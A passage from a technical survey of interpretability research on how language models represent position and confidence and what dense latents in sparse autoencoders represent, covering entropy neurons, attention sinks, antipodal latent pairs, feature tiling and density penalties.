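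In image models that use RoPE, by contrast, the rotations are essential for representing position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) studies transformers that divide an image into patches. Models with learned position vectors receive position once, at the input. In four RoPE models, removing every rotation reduced simple classifiers to chance at recovering a patch's position. When the rotations were off only in blocks 0 to 5, later blocks rebuilt much of the positional structure, reaching 0.50 to 0.71 on a normalised scale by block 11. An edit to position in an early layer of a RoPE model might therefore not last. In both kinds of model, position splits further into row and column.

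### How a neuron lowers confidence

At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to add up to one, which gives the probabilities for the next token. The model is confident if one token has nearly all the probability. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when all tokens are equally likely.

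Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model that had the 15th largest weights in the model but less effect on the relative sizes of the logits than any other neuron. Training penalises large weights, so the weights of a useless neuron should have shrunk. They suspected that this neuron worked through the final normalisation. When they forced its activation up, the normalisation divided by a much larger number and the entropy rose, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. A neuron one layer earlier writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and lowers the entropy.

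Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism of these *entropy neurons*. With the normalisation's learned scaling factors absorbed into the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and constant offsets left out, the logits are

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}},$$

where $m(x)$ and $\text{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of the coordinates of $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron adds a vector $w$ that the unembedding matrix ignores, so that $W_U w \approx 0$. The numerator then contributes the same as before, but the denominator is larger. If $w$ has a mean of zero and is at right angles to $x$, and $x$ has length $r$ after subtracting its mean, every logit shrinks by the factor

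$$s = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + \|w\|^2}}.$$

For example, let $r$ be 10 and let $w$ have length 17.3. The new length is $\sqrt{100 + 300} = 20$, so all the logits halve. With a vocabulary of three tokens, this could give:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 87% | 2 | 67% |
| B | 2 | 12% | 1 | 24% |
| C | 0 | 2% | 0 | 9% |

The entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits, but A still ranks first and C last. The neuron has the same effect as raising the temperature, a setting users can adjust to make a model's output more random. The size of the effect depends on what else is in the residual stream. If $r$ were 30, the same write would shrink the logits by only 13%.

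### Freezing the normalisation

If this account is right, an entropy neuron should lose most of its influence when the denominator can't change. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average value and recording the absolute change in the model's loss. They did this once with the normalisation free to respond, which gives the total effect (TE), and once with the denominator frozen at its original value, which gives the direct effect (DE). The share that passes through the normalisation is then

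$$1 - \frac{DE}{TE}.$$

In a test on 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing the normalisation denominator made no significant difference to the effect of 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but a large difference to that of six entropy neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The share of the effect that passed through the normalisation was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, most of the effect takes another route that the formula doesn't describe.

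*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removes layer normalisation from GPT-2 models, which disables the entropy neurons and leaves the models overconfident. In the original GPT-2 Medium, removing the three strongest of these neurons changed the entropy far more than the loss, as expected from their mechanism. But disabling them doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. With these neurons disabled, the compared models had matching entropies of about 2.785, though their losses still differed by 2%.

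On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to work as a hedge. Stolfo and colleagues found that it slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model incorrectly predicted with high confidence that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss.

Models also adjust confidence in at least one other way. Some last-layer neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons, directly raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. Unlike a change of scale, this can change which token ranks first. When a model is unsure, its output tends to move toward these token frequencies. In Pythia 1B, some token frequency neurons changed the distance between the output and the token frequencies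 about as much as the entropy neurons did.

### The directions the unembedding nearly ignores

Entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost exclusively to about a dozen directions that have almost no effect on the logits. These directions show up in the singular values of the unembedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along each of 768 perpendicular directions. Stolfo and colleagues found that the values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th. This is odd because the matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, which leaves enough room for every direction to affect the output.

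Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, may help create this near-null space. Of two otherwise identical Pythia 160M models, the one trained with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest among roughly the ten smallest. The researchers think dropout encourages redundant coding, which would free up some directions.

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied a wider set of such directions in three LLaMa2 models. He calls the 5% with the smallest singular values the dark subspace, which has 256 of the 5,120 dimensions in the 13-billion-parameter model. He found that the models use this subspace mainly for attention sinks, although he had first guessed that they might store global information there to keep it from interfering with next-token prediction. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so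 a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something, usually the start marker. In the 13B model, layer 3 writes a very long vector at the start marker, almost entirely in the dark subspace, and heads direct their unneeded attention there.

Cancedda confirmed this by swapping the dark components of activation vectors between texts. The swap changed every token except the start marker, whose vector is the same in all texts. Deleting the dark components had made the loss jump, and so did deleting them only at the start marker, but swapping them did not. When he kept the dark subspace and instead removed a quarter of all the directions after layer 12, those with the next-smallest singular values, the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

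The near-null directions therefore serve both confidence and attention. Deleting all of them in an early layer to change the model's confidence would also break its attention. In practice the two uses mostly don't interfere with each other, because the sink vector is at the start marker and the last few layers erase it before the output. Changing confidence alone requires targeting the right neurons or the final normalisation.

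### Where the confidence comes from

Position and confidence act on every token, yet each has a value we can name and components that write it. In GPT-2, we can also change each one while leaving most of the rest alone. This separation is exact for position at the input and approximate for confidence at the output.

Confidence fails the additive test for interactions because the scale $s$ multiplies each logit $l$. The four-term difference is $(s - s')(l - l')$, which isn't zero if both the scale and the logit change. But a product of two understandable factors is still a good decomposition, since we can study how the model ranks tokens separately from how it sets the scale.

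Confidence is harder to analyse because it summarises many earlier computations. Stolfo and colleagues traced one of these computations in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model 100-token passages, each repeated so that it could predict the second copy by copying the first. It does this using *induction heads*, which find the previous occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Entropy fell sharply during the repeat, and several entropy neurons changed their activation in a way that counteracted the fall. When the researchers capped the strongest neuron's activation at its first-pass average, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. For shorter repeats in natural text, the drop was up to 20%.

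The researchers then forced the main induction head to attend only to the first token, and the neuron's activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. Most of the head's influence on the neuron therefore seems to come from a general signal that the text is repeating, rather than from the particular token being copied. But adding the same average output during the first pass barely raised the activation, so something else must also contribute. They suspect that later layers combine several signals.

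Repetition is only one of these causes. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models have lower entropy when processing text they wrote themselves than text written by other models. The effect is essentially absent at around 2 billion parameters and reaches 0.1–0.4 nats (0.14–0.58 bits) at around 70 billion. A complete description of the entropy neurons would not explain how a model recognises its own writing. Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain how training after pretraining changes a model's confidence, because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after this training.

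## What dense latents in sparse autoencoders represent

Language models represent position and confidence at every token, so an SAE trained on their activation vectors has to reconstruct both, and its dense latents are the obvious place to look for them. Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents reflect something real in the model, though researchers have often dismissed them as noise or a by-product of training. Most of their evidence comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 25. They used the SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer.

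### Why dense latents come in pairs

Because a latent's value can't be negative, an SAE can split a variable that moves above and below its average along a direction $v$ between two opposite latents. If $q$ is the distance from the average,

$$q\,v = \text{ReLU}(q)\,v + \text{ReLU}(-q)\,(-v).$$

Only one of the two latents is active at a time, so each has a density of about 50%. In an SAE whose latents have thresholds, both stay off when $q$ is near zero. If $q$ follows a normal distribution and each latent switches on at one standard deviation, each density falls to 16%. With a threshold of 1.28 standard deviations, each density is 10%, the usual cutoff for a dense latent, even though $q$ is still present on every token.

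Sun and colleagues measure how close a latent comes to having an exact opposite. If latent $i$ reads the direction $e_i$ and writes the direction $d_i$, its antipodality score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\,\big[\cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)\big],$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. An opposite pair has two similarities near −1, so their product is near 1. Two near-copies of one latent would score just as high, but the researchers checked and found that scores near 1 came only from opposites. The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern also appears in a TopK SAE for GPT-2, and Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, had already reported it in a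 workshop paper that preceded the full study.

Gao and colleagues had earlier seen opposite pairs in GPT-2 small and interpreted them differently. They inspected the densest latents in several SAEs for layer 8 by hand and kept finding the same ones. The two densest both track position. One is active on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger through the text, and the other is active on about 35% and is stronger near the beginning, excluding the first token. A third, active on about 30%, marks the first token, where its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. Its values on later tokens are much smaller, and Gao and colleagues think these are interference. A fourth, active on about 20%, responds most to repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess notation.

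The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have an opposite, and the researchers could never interpret the less dense latent in each pair. They suspect that optimisation failed and that this latent only cancels spurious activations of the denser one.

We can tell whether one latent cancels another or the two split a signed variable by checking whether they are ever active on the same token. Cancellation requires them to be, while latents that split a signed variable never are. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that most dense latents had an opposite with which they were never active, which rules out cancellation for those pairs. Gao and colleagues may still be right that cancellation explains their latents, since being the first token is a yes-or-no property with no obvious negative side for a second latent to represent.

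The same workshop paper found that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector. We would expect this if they represent always-present variables. A feature with strength $a$ on a share $p$ of tokens adds $pa$ to the average activation vector, so rare features hardly affect the average, while an always-present variable contributes its full mean. The bias captures much of that average, so it points partly in the directions of the always-present variables.

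Opposite pairs seem to be specific to dictionaries that reconstruct activation vectors. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson found none among the ten densest features of a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder for Anthropic's Haiku model. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts the outputs of the model's layers of neurons. One of the ten features responds to tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence and another to possible ends of sentences or clauses, but the cosine similarity between their output directions is only −0.14. Chen and Batson see no reason to expect pairs here, because two opposite transcoder features would represent transformations with opposite effects rather than the positive and negative halves of one line.

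### Removing the dense subspace

If dense latents are just an artifact of SAE training, training should produce them from almost any activations. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer. They trained two TopK SAEs on a billion tokens of web text, one with 16,384 latents and one with 32,768. For each, they found the subspace the dense latents span, zeroed every activation vector's component in that subspace, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they picked an equal number of non-dense latents, removed the subspace those span, and trained a third SAE. They then measured the latents' densities on 100 million tokens from another corpus.

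With the dense subspace removed, the new SAEs learned virtually no dense latents at either dictionary size, while the control SAEs still learned many more. Longer training didn't eliminate dense latents, since their number levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps. Something in the activations therefore causes dense latents, rather than training producing a fixed number of them regardless of the data.

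The control is somewhat loose because it matches the number of latents removed, but not the number of dimensions or the amount of variance. If the dense latents come in opposite pairs, a hundred of them span only about fifty dimensions, while a hundred non-dense latents would span nearly a hundred. The dense subspace probably still contains much more variance, because dense latents cover the direction in which the activations vary most. Removing the same amount of variance from elsewhere would be a stricter test of whether the dense latents vanish because of what they represent.

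### Six kinds of dense latent

To find out what the dense latents represent, Sun and colleagues sorted them with automated tests.

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation beyond ±0.4 with distance from the last full stop, last line break or start of the text |
| Nullspace | Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores | More than 0.2 of the reading direction lies in the ten most ignored directions |
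| Alphabet | The next token's first letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | This property predicts the latent's activity with a score (AUC) above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |
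| Context-binding | Whichever of two topics the text is currently on | Over 75% of changes under steering go the intended way |

The researchers call the cutoffs reasonable for illustration. A few latents pass two of the tests. For the position test, the researchers used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each and measured how far the activation vector extends along the latent's direction, even when the latent was below its threshold. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph appear before layer 10, and latents for position in the whole text appear throughout the model. Inserting extra line breaks didn't affect one paragraph latent in layer 5, so it seems to track real paragraphs rather than formatting. The test can only find latents that mostly rise or mostly fall with distance. A latent that tracked one coordinate of a helix, like the one in GPT-2's position vectors, would rise and fall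 repeatedly and could score near zero.

The nullspace latents connect most directly to mechanisms that researchers had already found without SAEs. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents pass the nullspace test, but 75% of those are dense, and they make up 40% of all the dense latents in that SAE. Nullspace latents are hard to interpret from the text they fire on. However, the combined activation of one opposite pair closely follows the entropy of the model's predictions. Removing the pair's direction lowers the entropy, mostly through the final normalisation, as with the entropy neurons. Other nullspace latents have almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some may carry the attention-sink signal instead.

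Layer 25 also has 114 alphabet latents, 21 of which are dense and make up 20% of the layer's dense latents. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A latent for U is active on 11% of tokens, although far fewer English words begin with U. When it is active, the next token must usually start with another letter, so it may adjust the probability of a U token rather than predict that one comes next.

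Meaningful-word latents are mostly in the early layers. In a test on 10,000 sentences with part-of-speech labels, each latent was scored by averaging two rates, the share of its active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of its inactive tokens that aren't. Guessing would give 0.5, and many early dense latents reach about 0.8. Their density needs no special explanation, because a large share of the words in any text are nouns or verbs, and a latent that detects them will be active often.

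Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with enough active latents could just learn the directions of greatest variance. They saw many dense latents in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, when the SAE kept 256 or especially 512 latents per token. Sun and colleagues found that this explains few of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. One pair of latents with opposite directions covers most of the first principal component, and it persists when the sparsity or dictionary size changes, but nobody has a good interpretation of it. The other dense latents mostly lie outside the space spanned by the top five components.

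### Latents that change their meaning

One unusual class of dense latents, found in the middle layers, stays active over long stretches of text. In one article, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. A language model asked to explain one of these latents gave specific answers, such as a particular book series, when its five examples came from the same text, but vague ones, such as lists of related items, when they came from different texts.

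Any latent might seem specific if all the examples come from one text, so Sun and colleagues also tried steering, which means pushing the activation vector along a chosen direction while the model generates text. They gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair was active. The model then continued the passage once without steering and once steered toward each latent. To steer, they removed the pair's subspace from the activation vector and added a vector twice as strong as the latent's earlier activation in that passage. A separate language model classified each continuation as closer to one latent's phrases, closer to the other's, or unclear.

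For the eleven highest-scoring pairs, the judge called only 2–5% of cases unclear when it compared continuations with phrases from the same passage, but 53–80% when the phrases came from other passages. Part of this gap arises because a continuation naturally resembles the passage it continues, so the direction in which steering changed the verdict is better evidence. For one pair in layer 12, 76.5% of the changes went toward the intended latent, and for one in layer 13, 81.5% did. If steering only disturbed the model at random, we would expect about half. The analysis included only pairs with at least 40 changes, and with 40 changes, chance alone would give a share of 75% or more only about once in a thousand tries.

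Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction acts as a register, which holds whichever concept is currently active, but they can't rule out that it represents some general property too abstract to name. If it is a register, no single label will describe the latent across a whole corpus, because its meaning depends on the context. Someone who knows which two topics it separates in a particular text could still interpret it there.

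### From early to late layers

The share of latents that are dense is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. It also jumps in some of the first five layers at density thresholds of 5% and 10%, but not at 20% or 30%. Sun and colleagues attribute these jumps to variability in SAE training.

The dense latents in different layers don't all span the same subspace. The typical angle between two layers' dense subspaces is 0° if they overlap completely and 90° if they are unrelated. By this measure, layers 0–4 resemble one another, and so do layers 10–22, but the last few layers are quite different from both groups. Random sets of 100 non-dense latents gave angles near 90° for every pair of layers.

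This limits what we can conclude from the removal experiment, which used layer 25, where dense latents are unusually numerous and largely of kinds that shape the output. That layer may also be the best explained. Its nullspace and alphabet latents make up 60% of its dense latents if the two groups don't overlap, while Sun and colleagues estimate that they have explained less than half of dense latents overall.

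### Whether the dense subspace has a sparser code

Removing a subspace removes everything in it, regardless of how the contents were organised. Suppose twenty features point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and exactly one is active on each token, equally often and always with the same strength. An SAE could represent the whole plane with two pairs of opposite latents, one horizontal and one vertical. As long as none of the features lies exactly on an axis, each of these four latents has a density of 50%, and two are active on every token. The SAE could also use one latent per feature, each with a density of 5%, so that only one is active on every token. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If the SAE had used the four dense latents, removing the plane would eliminate them, even though a sparser code was available.

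The sparsity objective favours the second dictionary, but it needs sixteen more latents, which a small SAE may need for other features. We might therefore expect dense latents to split up in a larger SAE. The alphabet latents show a little of this, since the SAE has a latent for tokens beginning with "cu" with a density of only 0.6%, but it still has the dense latent for C as well. Dense features also remain in the transcoder that Anthropic's researchers studied. They were surprised that 30 million features hadn't been enough to split them, and took this as a hint that all of the dense features have some interpretable role. In what they describe as preliminary work, they offered plausible interpretations for 6 of the 10 densest, mostly concerning grammar or how text divides into tokens.

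*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues) adds a small linear map next to the SAE, with no sparsity requirement, to absorb up to 24 dimensions of each activation vector. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Removing the absorbed component multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components, which cover almost the same directions, multiplied it by 2.8. These results extend the evidence that dense latents have a real source from the last layer to a middle one, and suggest that the source occupies few dimensions.

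Deng and colleagues hypothesise that the component is inherently unsuitable for sparse representation. Their evidence shows that the component matters to the model, but it does not rule out a sparse code for it.

The linear map has no sparsity penalty, so it will absorb any content that fits in a few dimensions, even if a sparse code for that content exists. For example, it absorbed the topic of questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school and university subjects. Each question belongs to one subject, so a single active latent could in principle represent its topic. Removing the component reduced accuracy at identifying the topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related latents from the sparse dictionary left accuracy virtually unchanged. Deng and colleagues infer that sparse dictionaries represent this content redundantly and inefficiently, which is a weaker claim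 than saying they can't represent it.

Even if the dense subspace is real, the individual latents may not be meaningful. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, SAEs with different random starting weights learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. A simple calculation suggests why. If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, latents along the true directions give an average of 0.02 active latents per token. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, either feature activates both of them, and the average doubles to about 0.04. For two variables that are present on every token, the average is two with or without the rotation, so penalizing the number of active latents does not favor the true directions.

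Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their latents may span the right subspace without individually matching the model's own variables. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes penalising latents that fire often, and a commenter on it similarly warns that such latents could look uninterpretable because they are basis directions of a dense subspace. This may be why some of the latents remain unexplained, and interpreting the subspace as a whole might work better.

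Sparse features can also underlie latents that vary between SAEs but span a stable subspace. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features point in general directions, and the other twenty all lie in one plane. Each example is the sum of eight features, so if all features were equally likely to be chosen, each was active in 8% of examples. SAEs with different starting weights recovered the eighty almost perfectly. Latents for the other twenty reappeared in only about a quarter of the other SAEs, although the SAEs agreed much better on the subspace.

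Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, where unstable latents spanned a subspace that recurred across SAEs. This supports the mechanism but doesn't replicate the finding about dense latents, because the unstable latents had a lower average density (0.18%) than the stable ones (0.44%). They also caution that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

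In the synthetic data, clustering the examples in which only one unstable latent was active partly recovered the hidden features. This would be hard to do for dense latents because many are active at once. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, about 105 latents are each active on more than 10% of tokens, so an average of at least ten of them are active per token.

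## How the choice of basis and dictionary changes measured density

Suppose a network tracks four independent yes-or-no variables, each of which is "yes" on half of all tokens. It stores them along four orthogonal directions, as +1 for yes and −1 for no. An SAE can represent them exactly with eight latents, one for each value of each variable, or with sixteen latents, one for each combination of values.

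| | One latent per answer | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 8 | 16 |
| Density of each | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Active per token (L0) | 4 | 1 |
| Sum of latent values per token | 4 | 2 |

A single latent can detect a whole combination. If $s$ lists the combination's four values, then $s\cdot x$ is 4 when the activation vector $x$ equals $s$ and at most 2 otherwise. $\text{ReLU}(s\cdot x - 3)$ is therefore positive for that combination and zero for the other fifteen.

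Both common sparsity penalties, the number of active latents and the sum of their values, are lower for the sixteen latents. By the usual 10% threshold, every latent in the smaller dictionary is dense and none in the larger one is, although both dictionaries perfectly reconstruct the same network.

The sparser dictionary also hides the four variables. To tell whether one variable is "yes", we have to check whether the active latent is one of the eight combinations that include it. If a later layer uses only that variable, the layer will appear to depend on all sixteen latents.

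Worse, any function $F$ of the four variables becomes a plain sum over the sixteen latents. If $z_s$ is 1 when combination $s$ is active and 0 otherwise,

$$F = \sum_s F(s)\,z_s.$$

A dictionary with one entry for every possible input is a lookup table, and it can give a sparse, additive account of any function of those inputs. This includes parity, which can't be approximated by a sum of functions that each use only some of the variables. Such an account can therefore exist even if the network itself never splits the computation.

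Lookup tables quickly become large, since $n$ binary variables have $2^n$ combinations and each combination needs its own latent. Twenty variables would take about a million latents, compared with forty if each variable had one latent per answer. But dictionaries of that size exist, so lookup tables aren't only a problem for toy examples.

### An always-present quantity in bins

Now suppose the network stores a quantity that is present on every token and spread evenly over a range of width $w$. After subtracting the average, two opposite latents rebuild it exactly, each with a density of 1/2. We could instead cut the range into $n$ equal bins and give each bin a latent that always writes the bin's midpoint. The error is then spread evenly over a width of $w/n$, so the share of the variance left over is

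$$\frac{(w/n)^2/12}{w^2/12} = \frac{1}{n^2}.$$

With ten bins and one latent per bin, each latent has a density of 0.1, and 1% of the variance is left unexplained. Using a hundred bins reduces the density to 0.01 and the unexplained variance to 0.01%. L0 is 1 for the opposite pair and for either number of bins, because one latent is active per token.

An ordinary SAE can't build these bins if the quantity lies along a straight line. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent switches on when a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates passes a threshold. Along a line, that sum only rises or only falls, so it crosses the threshold at most once. The latent is active on everything to one side of the crossing, so it can't be active only on a stretch in the middle.

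A single latent can isolate a range of a quantity's values when those values lie along a curve. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 1, and the latent's direction points at one spot on the circle. The latent's weighted sum is then the cosine of the angle from that spot. With a threshold of 0.951, the latent is active only within 18 degrees on either side, which is a tenth of the circle. Ten such latents can cover the whole circle without overlapping, which researchers call tiling. In general, a latent can isolate a stretch of a curve only if a flat plane can separate that stretch from the rest.

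TopK SAEs are different because their latents compete. Suppose only the largest latent stays active, and latent $i$ computes $2m_i q - m_i^2$, where $q$ is the quantity and $m_i$ is a bin's midpoint. This equals

$$q^2 - (q - m_i)^2,$$

so the latent with the nearest midpoint wins, and the latents divide even a straight line into bins. (Adding the same constant to every latent keeps the values positive without changing the winner.) Still, training has little reason to find this solution, because the opposite pair is exact and also has one active latent per token.

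These differences also appear in SAEs trained on real models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B encode curved features mainly through groups of latents that each respond to a limited region. It also finds that TopK latents tend to divide the space by angle, while latents trained with a penalty on their summed values tend to divide it with flat boundaries.

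### Counting the characters in a line

The best-studied example of tiling in a large language model comes from text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model needs a count of the characters already in the current line. This count has a value at every token, so it is an always-present variable. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count, using a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.

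Ten latents each respond to a range of character counts. One, for example, is active at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Usually two are active at a time, so on average each latent covers about a fifth of the counts. None of the ten is always active, even though the character count they represent is always present.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. The ten latents reconstruct this curve closely, with slight kinks. To check that the model uses the curve, they worked within those six dimensions and replaced the average vector for the true count with the one for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only when the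 next token was a line break, so the count is present everywhere but matters mainly at the ends of lines.

A linear probe, which predicts the count as a weighted sum of coordinates, would have missed the curve. Its $R^2$ of 0.985 might suggest that the count lies along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues explain why a curve would suit a network better than a straight line, on which 150 values must either spread over an enormous range or sit too close together to tell apart. A curve also lets an attention head compare two quantities by rotation. One head rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a small offset, and attends strongly when the line is nearly full.

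If networks curve the variables that must be read precisely, those variables will tend to have sparse SAE latents, while variables that need only a rough value may stay nearly straight and have dense ones. This could partly explain why the dense position latents in GPT-2 simply grow stronger or weaker through the text. However, networks don't curve every variable. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found tiled curves for variables that the model can compute locally from token identity. Variables that required combining information across positions or extracting meaning had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations.

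### How finely a dictionary can tile

A larger dictionary might use a thousand latents to tile a curve that ten can tile, and the measured density would fall as the number of latents grew. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found this effect in small SAEs trained on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs tiled the circle more finely, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents.

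They worry that such tiling could use up latents that an SAE needs for rarer features. In their model, feature $i$ appears on a share $p_i$ of inputs and has a loss of $n_i^{-\beta}$ when the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents. The best allocation makes one extra latent equally valuable everywhere, so

$$p_i\,n_i^{-\beta-1} = \text{constant}, \qquad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

Common features therefore get more latents. Suppose the frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features an SAE with $N$ latents finds grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, ten times as many latents would find only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and all the others were discrete, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues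 assume that every feature is rare, but by the same logic an always-present variable would get the most latents, since representing it better would lower the loss on every token.

They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and one of their results suggests that many may not. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. This is probably because a latent needs a threshold below 0.5 to respond to the innermost points at all. At a distance of 2, the same latent is active whenever the cosine exceeds 0.25, which is 42% of the circle. Narrow latents would miss the innermost points. Gurnee and colleagues also found that dictionaries of different sizes tile the character count in very similar ways, so runaway tiling doesn't seem to occur there.

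A different kind of splitting did appear among three latents that were active at roughly 20–45 characters. One responded at all line widths, another responded most strongly on wide lines, and the third responded most strongly near the line's limit. These latents mix character count with line width, as the sixteen-latent dictionary mixes its four variables.

### A penalty on frequency

The density of an SAE's latents also depends on what its training penalises. The ordinary penalty on the number of active latents averages $\lambda\sum_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$, so it limits the mean density but not how much density varies between latents. A TopK SAE fixes $\sum_i p_i$ at $k$, so it doesn't control this variation either.

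Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, tried to remove high-frequency latents by adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. Up to constants, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

This is nearly the ordinary penalty for latents much rarer than $p_0$, and the squared term dominates for much denser ones. They decided against penalising the square alone because, with the mean density fixed, that would minimise the variance of the densities and so remove the rarest latents as well as the densest.

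The new term rewards splitting. Take a latent with a density of 50% and set $p_0$ to 0.1 for illustration:

| Latents | Ordinary penalty | With the squared term |
|---|---|---|
| One at 50% | 0.5λ | 3.0λ |
| Two at 25% | 0.5λ | 1.75λ |
| Five at 10% | 0.5λ | 1.0λ |

The team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and compared them with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs. The penalty removed high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution nearly unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs but compared well with Gated and TopK SAEs.

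Smith and colleagues measured the interpretability of each SAE latent by having a language model write an explanation of it and then use that explanation to predict how strongly the latent would respond to new text. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual values. They argue that a plain average of these scores is misleading, because an SAE could get an excellent average by having a huge number of latents for specific word pairs, even if it left everything else to a few uninterpretable latents that are always active. They therefore focus on an average weighted by how often each latent is active.

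The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, though the JumpReLU variants scored slightly lower. On the weighted average, the new penalty tended to beat the standard JumpReLU SAE, but Gated SAEs did best at low L0. Most SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, but SAEs with the new penalty became more interpretable beyond a certain point, and the team can't explain why.

They are unsure whether the method is an improvement. They didn't test it on practical uses such as steering, and they think some high-frequency latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody has interpreted yet. They also suspect the penalty may simply split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, which they call "sweeping the problem under the rug".

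The earlier warning that dense latents may be basis directions of a dense subspace came from the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, in a comment on this work. If so, he argued, breaking them up could move an SAE further from the model's own features while its interpretability scores improve. He also asked why the spread of densities should matter, since the standard penalty at least relates to description length, which is well defined. The team agreed that something like this is "pretty plausible" and called their penalty a proof of concept, but defended ad hoc training methods as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about. Bushnaq accepted that principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

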